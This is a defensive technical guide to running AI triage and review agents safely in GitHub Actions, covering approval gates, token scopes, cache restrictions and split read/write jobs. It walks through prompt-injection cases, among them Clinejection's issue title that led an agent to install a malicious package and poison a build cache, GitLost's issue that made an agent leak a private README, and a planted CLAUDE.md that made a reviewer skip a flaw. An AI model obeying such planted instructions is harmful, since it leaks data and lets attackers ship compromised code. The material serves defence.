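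| Trigger | Does the fork setting hold it? |
|---|---|
| `pull_request` | Yes |
| `pull_request_review`, `pull_request_review_comment` | Yes, according to GitHub |
| `pull_request_target` | No, at any level |
| `issues`, `issue_comment` | No |
| `workflow_run` | Not directly |

In an older public test, a review by an outside collaborator started a run despite the strictest approval setting. A project that starts an agent on reviews should therefore test this by submitting a review from a second account.

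When `workflow_run` links two workflows, holding the first for approval also delays the files it would pass to the second. But once a maintainer approves the first run, perhaps thinking it is only a harmless test, the second can start with secrets and write access without further approval.

Requiring maintainer approval adds little protection for most agents on public repositories. The setting covers the same events for which GitHub already withholds secrets, and the triggers that would give an agent its model key don't require approval. The setting matters more on self-hosted runners, where an outside contributor's code can reach the machine itself, and in private repositories whose administrators have chosen to send secrets to fork pull requests. GitHub describes the setting for public forks as a way to limit unexpected use of computing resources.

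Teams can easily misjudge which workflows an approval requirement covers. The infrastructure company Cloud Posse had long required approval before running workflows from pull requests. According to its *Security Update*, a researcher, Aviv Donenfeld, reported that this requirement didn't cover a `pull_request_target` workflow for previewing the company's documentation. Cloud Posse removed the workflow and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

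The December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, did more damage. According to *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026), attackers opened a pull request with a malicious branch name, which a workflow inserted into a shell command. They poisoned the project's build cache, and four releases containing a cryptominer reached PyPI, the public index of Python packages. GitHub had built maintainer approval to stop cryptomining, but it could not hold this workflow because the workflow ran on `pull_request_target`.

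Projects can also switch such triggers off. Fiedler and Larson (2026) report doing this across the three GitHub organisations that the Python Software Foundation manages, in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*. Organisations on GitHub's Team and Enterprise plans can block a trigger in all their repositories with one policy, while those on the Free plan must block it in each repository separately. Blocking the trigger removes the exposure, but it also disables any automatic agent review that depended on it.

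### Approval by label

A label that starts the agent can serve as an approval gate if a maintainer applies it only after reading the contribution. This works for issues and pull requests, including under `pull_request_target` if the project's policy allows that trigger. When it runs, the workflow still needs to check the account that applied the label.

A workflow that listens for both `opened` and `labeled` needs a condition that names the approval label. Otherwise it starts before anyone has approved the run. According to GitHub, opening an issue that already has two labels starts such a workflow three times.

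With pull requests, the contributor can also change the code after a maintainer approves it. Suppose a maintainer reads commit A and applies the label, and the contributor then pushes commit B before the runner fetches the code. If the job fetches the branch by name or the pull request by number, it gets B, which the maintainer hasn't read.

The job can avoid this by using the commit hash in the event record. Git calculates the hash from the commit's contents, so the contributor can't change what it refers to:

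```yaml
on:
  pull_request_target:
    types: [labeled]
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  review:
    if: github.event.label.name == 'agent-review'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          BASE: ${{ github.event.pull_request.base.sha }}
          HEAD: ${{ github.event.pull_request.head.sha }}
        run: |
          gh api -H "Accept: application/vnd.github.diff" \
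            "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/compare/$BASE...$HEAD" > change.diff
```

This job saves the proposed change as text for the agent to read. It leaves out the check on the person who applied the label.

The hash protects against pushes after the label event, but not against a push while the maintainer is still reading. If B arrives after the maintainer has loaded the page but before they apply the label, the event record contains B's hash, and the job fetches B even though the maintainer hasn't read it. To prevent this, the maintainer has to state which commit they read. A workflow with the manual trigger `workflow_dispatch` can take the pull request number and the hash as inputs, and stop if the hash no longer matches the latest commit. Only people with write access can start such a workflow.

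A more serious mistake is to start the job on every push and check whether the pull request has the label. The label stays when the contributor pushes again, so one approval covers every later commit. Running the job only on the `labeled` event avoids this, but the maintainer then has to remove and reapply the label for each new version.

Some projects want the agent to see the contributor's full version of the repository, not just the diff. Under `pull_request_target`, the checkout action blocks fork code even if the job specifies a reviewed commit hash. GitHub extended this block to older supported versions of the action in July, so label-triggered workflows that used a floating version such as `v4` could stop working even if nobody edited them. Maintainers can set the action's "unsafe" override, but should do so only if nothing in the job will execute the fetched files or load them as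 the agent's instructions.

Pinning the run to a commit hash keeps only the files from changing. The contributor can still edit the pull request description after approval, so the job also has to take the description from the event record, and the agent must not be able to fetch a newer version.

### Approval through a protected environment

Maintainers can also put the agent's secrets in an environment and give it required reviewers. A job that refers to the environment then waits until one of them approves. The job neither starts nor receives the environment's secrets before then (GitHub). Maintainers add it to the agent's job with one line:

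```yaml
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: agent-review
```

An environment can make an agent wait for approval whatever event started the workflow, including an issue, a comment or `pull_request_target`. Approval does not give secrets to a `pull_request` run from a fork, so that run still can't use a stored model key.

An environment is harder to bypass by mistake than a label condition. According to GitHub, only jobs that refer to the environment can read its secrets, so a maintainer who deletes that reference also removes the job's access to the agent's key. This works only if the key is stored nowhere else, because other jobs can read a copy in the repository's ordinary secrets without approval. The environment also does not restrict access to the GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub issues to every job, and it does not isolate a job on a self-hosted runner from the machine.

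Restricting an environment to certain branches does not replace requiring a reviewer. GitHub treats a `pull_request_target` run as coming from the default branch, so an environment restricted to `main` accepts the run even when an outside contributor's pull request triggered it.

Waiting for a reviewer worsens the timing problem because hours may pass before anyone looks. The job's event record keeps the commit hash from when the run began, while the pull request page shows the latest commit. An attacker could open a pull request with hostile content, wait for the run to appear in the queue, then push a clean version. The reviewer would read the clean version and approve a run that uses the hostile one.

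Pinning the job to the hash in its event record does not stop a reviewer from approving a hostile commit they haven't read, since the hash belongs to that commit. The reviewer needs to know which commit is waiting, so the workflow can put its hash in the run's title with `run-name`. It can also cancel older waiting runs when a new commit arrives. After approval, the job should compare its hash with the pull request's latest commit and stop if they differ. The reviewer still has to compare the hash in the title with the one they read, because an attacker can pass the job's check by restoring an earlier commit.

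GitHub (2023) added an option that stops reviewers from approving runs they triggered. For agents, this matters mostly when a maintainer starts a run on an outside contributor's issue, because a second person then has to approve it. A project with one active maintainer can't use the option for those runs. Required reviewers are available on all current plans for public repositories, but private repositories need GitHub Enterprise.

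### Runs that GitHub holds automatically

On 28 July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them (GitHub, 2026). This responds to attacks that use stolen GitHub credentials to push a workflow file that steals more credentials. Approval requires an authenticated web session, so an attacker who has only an access token can't approve the run through GitHub's API. The protection covers public repositories on github.com and needs no setup.

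GitHub has not disclosed which signals trigger a hold or how often it expects to stop harmless runs, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests that GitHub inspects issues or pull requests for prompt injection. A hostile issue triggers the maintainers' own unchanged workflow, so GitHub may find nothing to flag. The hold could still help if an attacker steals a credential through an agent and uses it to push a malicious workflow.

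### What a maintainer can notice

GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the changed files and watch for edits to workflow files. TechRepublic adds that they should check who started the run, what permissions it requests and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. This advice suits the attacks that approval was built for, such as a workflow edited to download a mining program, which would look suspicious to an experienced maintainer.

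An agent can also act on the description, the comments and any documentation it reads, so the maintainer has to inspect much more. Some of that text is invisible on the page, including HTML comments. Isbarov and colleagues cite a 2025 attack on coding assistants, the Rules File Backdoor, that used invisible characters to get instructions past human reviewers. Software is better than people at finding hidden text. A small script without access to secrets can list HTML comments, unusual characters and changes to agent configuration files before a maintainer decides whether to approve the run.

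Plainly visible instructions can be harder to judge. In one attack that Isbarov and colleagues tested, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a CLAUDE.md file. The file told the reviewing agent not to comment on a certain kind of code because a separate security team checked it. Claude followed the instruction and missed the flaw, which it had caught when the file was absent. Many companies divide reviews this way, so a maintainer could easily take the wording for ordinary guidance. A new or edited agent instruction file in an outsider's pull request is a more reliable warning sign than the file's wording.

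Maintainer approval can stop attacks that are obvious to anyone who looks at the pull request. Isbarov and colleagues filled a pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters to run up the project's model bill. One run cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, so they estimate that a hundred such pull requests would cost $32 to $111. Removing the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, because the project still pays for the model to read the text. A maintainer who sees a description that long can avoid the charge by declining the run.

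### How much protection approval gives

Isbarov and colleagues treat approval as all or nothing. Refusing a run stops every attack, but an approved run is fully exposed because the gate neither restrains the agent nor sanitises the contribution. They call approval an effective authorisation boundary, but one that makes automatic review depend on a person looking first.

The protection from maintainer approval depends on how often maintainers would refuse a hostile run. If they reject a share *d* of hostile contributions, and an attack on an agent that runs without approval succeeds with probability *p*, requiring approval reduces that probability to (1 − *d*)*p*. A maintainer who approves everything has a *d* of zero and provides no protection. The formula assumes that the attacks maintainers miss are no more effective than the ones they catch, which is optimistic because a skilled attacker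 will try to fool both the maintainer and the model.

Nobody appears to have measured *d* for agent workflows. Even if *d* is high, a persistent attacker can still succeed. If maintainers catch 90% of hostile contributions and judge each one independently, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A maintainer who catches the first attempt will probably read the next ones more carefully, but an attacker can spread the attempts over many projects.

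Approval therefore works best when the agent can do only limited harm if a maintainer approves a run by mistake, and it is a poor reason to give the agent a more powerful token.

### Delay, queues and habitual approval

Requiring approval removes the immediate response that led many projects to automate. A contributor in another time zone may wait a day for a review that the agent could write in minutes. The wait recurs with each new commit, so a newcomer who pushes five small corrections may need five approvals.

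Requiring approval for issue triage removes nearly all the benefit of automating it, because a maintainer who has read an issue carefully enough to rule out hidden instructions has done most of the work of choosing its labels. Approval makes more sense for pull requests, which a maintainer has to read before merging anyway, and for expensive tasks such as asking an agent to write a fix.

Frequent requests also make approval less careful. Nearly all contributions are harmless, so approving is nearly always right, and maintainers get little practice at refusing. TechRepublic warns against approving unclear cases just to clear the queue. How quickly maintainers form this habit in CI work is unknown, but requiring approval for every push encourages it.

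A project can require approval less often by running tests that need no secrets outside the gated environment, so that only the agent's job waits. Required reviewers hold every job that refers to the environment, including those for the maintainers' own pull requests. To avoid this, a project can create a second environment without reviewers and use it only for runs started by people with confirmed write access. The second environment needs its own copy of the model key, and an error in the access check would let a stranger's run reach that environment without approval.

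## How much does a read-only token limit the damage?

A hijacked agent can't use a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN to push code, publish a release or edit other people's issues. But the setting doesn't restrict other credentials in the job or access to the build cache, a store of files that workflows share to save time. The agent can also still reveal anything it can read. The Clinejection attack of February 2026 probably began with an issue-triage agent whose token the maintainers had already restricted.

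### The permissions key

Maintainers set the token's access with the `permissions` key. The key applies to every job when placed at the top of a workflow file, and a `permissions` key inside a job replaces the top-level setting for that job. Each permission covers one area, such as `contents` for code and releases or `issues` for the issue tracker, and most accept `read`, `write` or `none`. According to GitHub, listing any permission sets the unlisted ones to `none`.

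GitHub sets a job's access by starting from the enterprise, organisation or repository default, then applying the workflow's settings and then the job's. For fork pull requests, it then limits the token to read-only, unless an administrator has chosen to send write tokens to forks. The other triggers have no such final limit, so if the workflow file grants too much access by mistake, the job gets that access.

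All steps in a job share one token, so a maintainer can't give write access to the step that posts a comment without also giving it to the agent's step in the same job. Many projects therefore move writes to a separate job.

### Why older repositories may still issue write tokens

If a workflow has no `permissions` key, its jobs get the default permissions. In the early years of Actions, these let every workflow read and write almost everything in its repository. GitHub made the default read-only in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories, as Houwing recounts. Existing ones had to opt in. A new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's setting, so one created in 2026 can still issue write tokens if the organisation predates the change and nobody has updated its default.

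Another old default lets workflows approve pull requests, and their approvals could count towards the number a project requires before merging. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to block these approvals but left them allowed by default so that existing workflows kept working. A hijacked review agent with write access to pull requests could therefore approve the attacker's change.

Switching an old organisation to the read-only default breaks every workflow that relied on write access without declaring it. Maintainers can protect an agent workflow sooner, without affecting other workflows, by adding a `permissions` block to it. They need the block even after the switch, because anyone who can edit a workflow file can request more access than the default grants.

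### A minimal block for an analysis job

An analysis job that reads the code and an issue needs two permissions:

```yaml
permissions: {}
jobs:
  analyse:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
```

The empty braces at the top remove all permissions, so a job that someone adds later starts with none. For pull request review, `pull-requests: read` replaces `issues: read`. An agent that only chooses labels from the text in the event record doesn't need to call GitHub, so its job can keep the empty permissions block.

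The shorthand `permissions: read-all` lets the token read Dependabot alerts, which list known vulnerabilities in the project's dependencies, and code scanning alerts, which may describe flaws that the maintainers haven't fixed. Outsiders normally can't see either, even in a public repository, so a triage agent with `read-all` could reveal the project's open security problems in a reply to a stranger.

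The main drawback of a minimal permissions block is some trial and error, because a step that lacks a permission fails and the maintainers have to work out which one to add. The agent also can't post its own results.

### The model provider's key

Most agents need an API key for a paid model, and the workflow's `permissions` setting has no effect on that key. By default, every program in a GitHub Actions job runs with the same level of trust. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of Agentic Workflows, explains that keys normally sit in environment variables and configuration files visible to every process on the machine. An agent with shell access can search those places, the logs, and the system's information about running processes.

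GitHub solves this by keeping the key in a proxy, which runs in a separate container from the agent. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them to the provider. The agent's container never holds the key, so even an attacker who runs arbitrary code there can't read it. A separate gateway protects the credentials for the agent's other tools in the same way.

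OpenAI's Codex Action also uses a proxy, but runs it on the same machine as the agent. By default, the action removes the agent's administrator rights first, because a program with those rights could read the key from the proxy's memory. Later steps in the job lose administrator rights too, so steps that need them, such as installing system packages, have to come earlier.

A proxy stops an attacker from stealing the key, but a hijacked agent can still spend the project's money through the proxy until the run ends. Giving the agent a separate key with a low spending limit caps the loss, though the agent can then reach that limit on a busy day and stop working for everyone.

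The container around the agent also makes the agent harder to use. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and other software already on the runner, and installing them again inside the container would duplicate work and require access to more websites. As a compromise, GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the host's file system and covers selected paths with empty directories. A project that uses an agent action without this design would have to build and maintain something similar.

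According to GitHub, the `copilot-requests: write` permission in Agentic Workflows lets Copilot call the model with the job's own token, so the project doesn't have to store a model key. The organisation needs a Copilot subscription and pays for the requests through it. Someone who stole the token could presumably make requests at the organisation's expense, but only until the token expired.

### Personal tokens and cloud identities

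Maintainers often add a personal access token because the GITHUB_TOKEN can't do something they need, such as reaching a second repository. The workflow's `permissions` block doesn't restrict a personal token, which acts with its owner's access. An older "classic" token can cover every repository its owner can reach. The owner can limit a fine-grained token to selected repositories and permissions, and can give it an expiry date.

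A token from a GitHub App is safer because it expires after an hour and doesn't depend on one person's account. The project has to create the App and protect its private key. Anyone with that key can create new tokens at any time, so it should stay out of the agent's job.

A job can access a cloud account without stored credentials. With the permission `id-token: write`, it can ask GitHub for a signed statement of its identity, using a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC). The cloud provider checks the statement and returns short-lived credentials. GitHub notes that this permission doesn't allow any change to the repository, despite the word "write". It can still give an agent access to a production database if the cloud account trusts the job.

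Cloud policies often trust more workflows than the maintainers intended. A workflow triggered by an issue runs on the default branch, so its identity token can name the same repository and branch as a real deployment from main. A policy that checks only those two will accept the agent's job too. Maintainers can avoid this by leaving the `id-token` permission out of the agent's job, or by making the policy require an environment that only the deployment job uses. These policies take more work to set up than storing a key in the project's settings.

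When the workflow doesn't supply a token, Claude Code Action uses a similar exchange to get one for Anthropic's GitHub App. The App's token can write to the repository even if the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN is read-only. Maintainers who want the read-only setting to apply to the action have to pass it the GITHUB_TOKEN and omit `id-token: write`.

### The token that checkout leaves behind

The checkout action needs the GITHUB_TOKEN to fetch a private repository, and by default it saves a copy for later Git commands. Older versions put the copy in the repository's Git configuration, where the *GitInject* attack found it. Version 6 moved it to a separate file in the runner's temporary directory, where other programs in the job can still read it. The action deletes the copy only when the job ends, after the agent has finished.

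One setting prevents this:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v6
  with:
    persist-credentials: false
```

Checkout still uses the token to fetch the code, then removes it before the next step starts. Removing it matters most when the token has write access. On a public repository, a stored read-only token gives an attacker little beyond what anyone can already download.

The drawback is that later Git commands can't push, or fetch more from a private repository, unless the workflow explicitly gives them a token. An analysis job on a public repository rarely needs to do either.

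The setting removes only the copy of the token that checkout made. An agent action may also have the token, since GitHub makes it available to every action in the job even if the workflow doesn't pass it on. A program with administrator rights can also search the memory of the runner process, a method attackers used in 2025 after compromising the popular action tj-actions/changed-files. It is therefore still necessary to limit what the token can do, even after removing the copy on disk.

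### GitLost and access to other repositories

Read access can be dangerous if the agent can also publish. Levi's *GitLost* described an attack in July 2026 that used a public issue to extract the contents of a private repository. Levi works for Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

The test used a GitHub Agentic Workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The GITHUB_TOKEN covers only the repository that contains the workflow, so this access requires an additional credential.

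Levi's team opened an issue that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched README files from a public repository and a private one, then posted their contents in a public comment. The attacker didn't need to write code or have access to the organisation.

The agent used only abilities that the workflow had given it. Agentic Workflows checks an agent's proposed writes before carrying them out, and one check removes secrets such as tokens. But a private README can be ordinary prose, which a search for secrets is unlikely to flag. Levi also found that GitHub's guardrails against this kind of leak failed after a small change in the issue's wording.

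Levi's team ran the demonstration on repositories it controlled and tried several variations before one worked. The demonstration shows that the leak is possible but gives no success rate, and nothing in the account suggests that attackers had used the technique. Levi reports the same result with other triggers, so the assignment step wasn't essential.

The fix is to give an agent that reads strangers' issues access to only one repository. On a public repository, the agent can then reveal little that isn't already public, provided the job holds no secrets and the token can't read security alerts. With that restriction, Levi's attack would have failed because the agent could not have fetched the private file.

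This makes the agent less useful to companies whose public project depends on private code, since it can't search that code for the cause of a bug. They can let it read a few named public repositories, or run a second agent in the private repository that only employees can start. GitHub has said it plans controls based on whether a repository is public and on the role of an item's author. Such controls could let an agent read private code but prevent it from replying in public afterwards.

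### How a triage agent could lead to a Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to triage new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and its tools included a shell, a file editor and web access. The workflow restricted the GITHUB_TOKEN, and the only other secret directly exposed was an Anthropic key. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw, explains how an attacker could get from this workflow to Cline's publishing credentials.

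The workflow inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. In a copy of the repository, Khan used a title that led Claude to install a package containing an attacker's script. The script ran during installation, before the model could inspect it. One success would have been enough, and Claude complied in every attempt, though Khan did not report how many there were.

The attacker's code could then reach the build cache, where workflows save downloaded dependencies for later runs to reuse. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, GitHub scopes caches by branch or tag, not by workflow or job. Cline's triage workflow and its nightly release workflow both ran on the default branch, so they shared a cache.

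A program can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one through GitHub's API requires `actions: write`, which the triage job lacked. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache grows beyond its limit, normally 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the real dependencies, then save malicious files under the same names. In November 2025, GitHub switched from removing entries once every 24 hours to removing them as soon as a cache passed the limit, which let an attacker complete this part of the attack within minutes, in a single run.

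The nightly release workflow would restore the malicious files at about 2 a.m. UTC and run them in a job that held Cline's publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish normal releases, because two of the three marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, Cline used the same package for nightly and normal releases. Cline told Khan that its production release workflows required a maintainer's approval, but an attacker with the nightly tokens could avoid that approval by publishing from any computer.

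Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after several attempts to reach Cline. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day, stopped using caches in its publishing workflows and replaced its credentials. But it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one kept working. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that all the old tokens were invalid.

On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's own program was unchanged, but the new version also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' computers. The release was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Cline saw no malicious behaviour from it. Someone with the same token could have published something much more harmful.

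The exact start of the attack is uncertain. Khan found signs of cache poisoning in failed nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. Khan could not confirm that the attacker had entered through the triage agent, but calls it the most obvious path. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry also qualifies this link with "reportedly". However, the first step worked in the test on the copied repository, and a restricted GITHUB_TOKEN didn't prevent it.

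### Restricting the cache

The `permissions` key could not have protected Cline's cache because GitHub controls access to the cache with a separate token. Khan had shown in 2024 that a workflow with a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN and no secrets could poison the cache. Until recently, any workflow on the default branch could write to that branch's cache, even if the workflow file didn't mention caching.

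Since June 2026, GitHub has given a run only read access to the default branch's cache if people other than the repository's collaborators can trigger the event (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This covers `issue_comment` and `pull_request_target`, and by the same rule it covers the `issues` trigger that Cline used. A fork's run under plain `pull_request` can still write, but to a separate cache that runs on the default branch don't use.

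Runs started by `push`, `schedule` or `workflow_dispatch` can still write to the default branch's cache. GitHub treats these runs as trusted, including nightly triage runs and runs that a maintainer starts manually on an outsider's issue.

For those runs, maintainers can use `cache-mode`, which *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a least-privilege control. In the proposal GitHub shared with users before the release, the setting applied to a whole workflow or a single job and accepted `write`, `read` or `none`. An agent's job should use `read` if it needs stored dependencies and `none` otherwise.

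Read access to the cache carries a smaller risk, but an agent can still reveal whatever it finds there. GitHub therefore warns against storing secrets in the cache. Even a pull request from a fork can restore the default branch's cache.

These restrictions slow some runs. When GitHub blocks a cache save, the job continues with a warning, but the next run may have to download the same files again. GitHub suggests filling the cache from a separate workflow that runs on `push`, which outsiders can't trigger, and letting the other workflows read from that cache.

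Release jobs shouldn't use the cache at all. One person who replied to GitHub's proposal pointed out that a nightly build with write permission could still poison a release that reads the same cache. Khan also recommends that jobs with publishing credentials install their dependencies from scratch, which adds a few minutes to each release.

### Limiting what a stolen publishing token can do

Cline's mistake with the npm token was possible because the token remained valid until someone deleted it. After the attack, Cline added support for publishing with short-lived OIDC credentials, which remove the need for a permanent npm token. Malicious code inside the release job can still publish while the job runs, and an attacker can keep using any old token that hasn't been deleted.

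Khan suggests publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own credentials, so that someone who steals a token from the nightly job can't use it to replace the version most people use. On marketplaces that tie tokens to publishers, the project also needs a second publisher account. People who want nightly versions have to install them from the new location.

npm has offered another option since September 2026. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced a token that can submit a new version for review but can't publish it. A maintainer approves the release with two-factor authentication, and npm rejects any attempt to publish directly with the token. An attacker who stole one from a nightly job could submit a malicious version, but users wouldn't receive it unless a maintainer approved it.

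The token can still mark versions as deprecated and move a label such as "latest" to another existing version, so an attacker could direct new users to an old release with known flaws. Requiring approval also delays nightly releases until a maintainer is available.

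## How can the job that reads be separated from the job that writes?

A triage or review agent is useful only if its conclusions reach the issue or pull request, so some part of the workflow needs write access. All steps in a job share one token, so the agent must run in a separate job to be kept from that access. The analysis job runs the agent without write permission and outputs a structured request, such as a list of labels. The write job has write permission but never runs a model. It checks the request with ordinary code and carries out only what the maintainers allow.

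GitHub-hosted runners start each job on a new machine, so an attacker who takes over the analysis job can't reach the write job's token. The attacker can still influence the request that the analysis job sends to the write job, so the protection depends on what a request can contain and how strictly the write job checks it.

### An issue labeller in two jobs

This workflow uses Codex Action to label new issues:

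```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions: {}
jobs:
  analyse:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    outputs:
      request: ${{ steps.codex.outputs.final-message }}
    steps:
      - id: codex
        uses: openai/codex-action@v1
        with:
          openai-api-key: ${{ secrets.OPENAI_API_KEY }}
          allow-users: "*"
          prompt: |
            Choose up to two labels for this issue: bug, docs, question.
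            Reply only with JSON such as {"labels": ["bug"]}.
            Title: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
            Body: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
  write:
    needs: analyse
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      issues: write
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          REQUEST: ${{ needs.analyse.outputs.request }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
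        run: |
          labels=$(jq -nr '
            env.REQUEST | fromjson
            | if keys == ["labels"]
                and (.labels | type == "array" and length <= 2)
                and (.labels - ["bug", "docs", "question"] == [])
              then .labels | join(",")
              else error("request rejected") end')
          if [ -n "$labels" ]; then
            gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --repo "$GITHUB_REPOSITORY" --add-label "$labels"
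          fi
```

The script in the write job accepts the model's reply only if it is a JSON object with a single field, `labels`, containing at most two items from the maintainers' list. Any other reply stops the script before it contacts GitHub. An empty list passes the check and changes nothing.

The prompt names the same three labels, but only to make the model's answers useful. If a hostile issue causes the model to ignore the prompt, the script still rejects every other label. The issue number comes from the event record, so the model's output can't change which issue gets labeled. Through this write job, an attacker can at most affect the issue tracker by putting the wrong label on their own issue.

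### Why two jobs are not enough

OpenAI's labeller for the Codex repository already had two jobs when Wang and colleagues reported it as vulnerable. In their simplified version, the second job took the issue number from the event and quoted each label in the shell command, so an attacker couldn't redirect it to another issue or run a command. But it didn't check the labels against a list of allowed ones. An attacker could therefore give their issue any of the repository's existing labels, including one that triggers other automation.

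Separating the jobs addresses only one of the two patterns that Wang and colleagues define. It limits the damage from Prompt-to-Agent injection, because a hijacked agent has no write access. In Prompt-to-Script injection, a later script acts on the model's output with the workflow's permissions, and it can still do this from a separate job.

Of the 496 exploitable workflows that Wang and colleagues confirmed, 419 were open to Prompt-to-Script injection and 103 to Prompt-to-Agent injection, with 26 open to both. These counts include workflows that call the model and run the script in the same job, so they don't show how often two-job designs fail. GitHub's ai-inference action accounted for 393 of the 496 workflows. It only returns text, so all 393 must be Prompt-to-Script cases, which leaves 26 such cases among all the other actions. The large Prompt-to-Script total therefore mostly reflects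 how often projects feed a plain model's reply into a script without checking it.

In Google's example of scheduled triage with run-gemini-cli, one job had Gemini read a batch of issues and return issue numbers with labels, and a second job applied the labels. The workflow validated the labels but didn't check that each number belonged to the batch, so a hostile issue could cause the second job to relabel a different issue or pull request. Because the example's GitHub call replaces all the labels on an item, an attacker could also have removed labels that maintainers had added. More than 100 workflows had copied the example or a close variant before Google fixed it.

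A GitHub template for summarising new issues had a more serious flaw. It asked a model without tools for a one-paragraph summary, then inserted the reply between single quotes in a shell command. This allowed ordinary shell injection, because a single quote in the reply could end the quoted text early and the shell would treat the rest as code. The step's token could write to issues. The template had already stored the reply in an environment variable, but the command didn't use it. GitHub corrected the command in late February 2026. Projects that had copied the template kept the flaw, and 93 of the 519 findings from TaintAWI, the researchers' detection tool, came from the old version.

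### What the write job has to check

The failures above correspond to missing checks, most of which take only a line or two in the labeller:

| Check | In the labeller | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | One object with one field, which holds a list | Extra fields or unexpected data that the script might misread |
| Allowed values | Three named labels | Labels that start other automation or hide the issue |
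| Count limit | Two labels | Floods of labels, comments or issues |
| Escaping | The reply stays in an environment variable | Shell commands hidden in the reply |
| Fixed target | The issue number from the event | Changes to other people's issues |

A scheduled run has no single issue in its event record, so the write job needs a list of the issues it may change. A separate job can save the issue numbers before the agent starts, and the write job can reject any number not on that list. One hostile issue can still affect the labels of others in the same batch, because the agent reads them together. Running the agent once per issue prevents this but takes more model calls.

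Comments are harder to check than labels because they have no list of correct values. If the project needs only a few standard replies, the model can return the name of a reply, such as "needs-version", and the write job can post the text the maintainers wrote for it. This prevents an attacker from writing the comment but rules out answers specific to the issue.

Quoting free text for the shell is not enough, because GitHub also acts on some text. An `@` followed by a name sends a notification, and "fixes #123" in a pull request description can close that issue when someone merges the change. The write job should disable such text, limit the length and remove unexpected links. It should also remove HTML comments, which another agent might read.

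An agent that proposes code can return a patch. The write job can then reject changes to files such as workflows, apply the patch to a fresh copy of the repository, and open a pull request. It shouldn't build or test the patched code, since that would run the agent's code in the job that holds the write token.

The job that writes also shouldn't reuse the agent's working directory. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes an attack in which a hijacked agent plants a Git configuration file there. If a process with a token later runs Git in that directory, the planted settings could make Git run a command or treat the directory as a copy of another repository.

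### Passing results from `pull_request` to `workflow_run`

Some review agents need the results of running a contributor's code, such as test logs. The usual solution is two workflows. The first runs the tests under `pull_request`, without secrets or write access, and saves the results as an artifact, which is a set of files attached to the run. The second starts under `workflow_run`, downloads the artifact and can use secrets and write access.

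An agent that needs a stored model key has to run in the second workflow, which should therefore have separate analysis and write jobs. Putting the agent and the write token in one `workflow_run` job would lose the separation.

The contributor controls everything in the artifact because they can rewrite the `pull_request` workflow to upload anything, including a report that all tests passed. A review agent that reads this report is reading the contributor's text, even though it came from the project's CI system.

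The pull request number is an easy mistake to make here. GitHub's event record often has no pull request number when the change comes from a fork, so many workflows save it in the artifact. A contributor can replace it with another number and have the agent's review posted on someone else's pull request. The privileged workflow can instead look up the number from values that GitHub recorded:

```yaml
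- env:
    GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
    OWNER: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.head_repository.owner.login }}
    BRANCH: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.head_branch }}
    SHA: ${{ github.event.workflow_run.head_sha }}
  run: |
    gh api -X GET "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/pulls" \
      -f state=open -f head="$OWNER:$BRANCH" \
      --jq '.[] | select(.head.sha == env.SHA) | .number' > pr-number
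    [ "$(wc -l < pr-number)" -eq 1 ]
```

The last line stops the job unless exactly one open pull request matches. This check also rejects a run if the contributor has pushed a newer commit since the tests started.

Unpacking the artifact over a checked-out repository can also be dangerous, because a file from the contributor can replace a script that a later step runs. The job should unpack the artifact into an empty directory, read only the files it expects and never execute them. Wang and colleagues excluded this kind of attack, known as artifact poisoning, from their study, so their 496 cases don't show how common it is.

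If the agent only needs to read the proposed change, the analysis job can fetch the diff from GitHub as text instead of using an artifact, which avoids the problem.

### Safe outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a built-in version of this design called safe outputs. Maintainers list the permitted operations, and the compiler generates the jobs and checks. The rules for the labeller above take five lines:

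```yaml
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, docs, question]
    max: 1
    max-labels: 2
```

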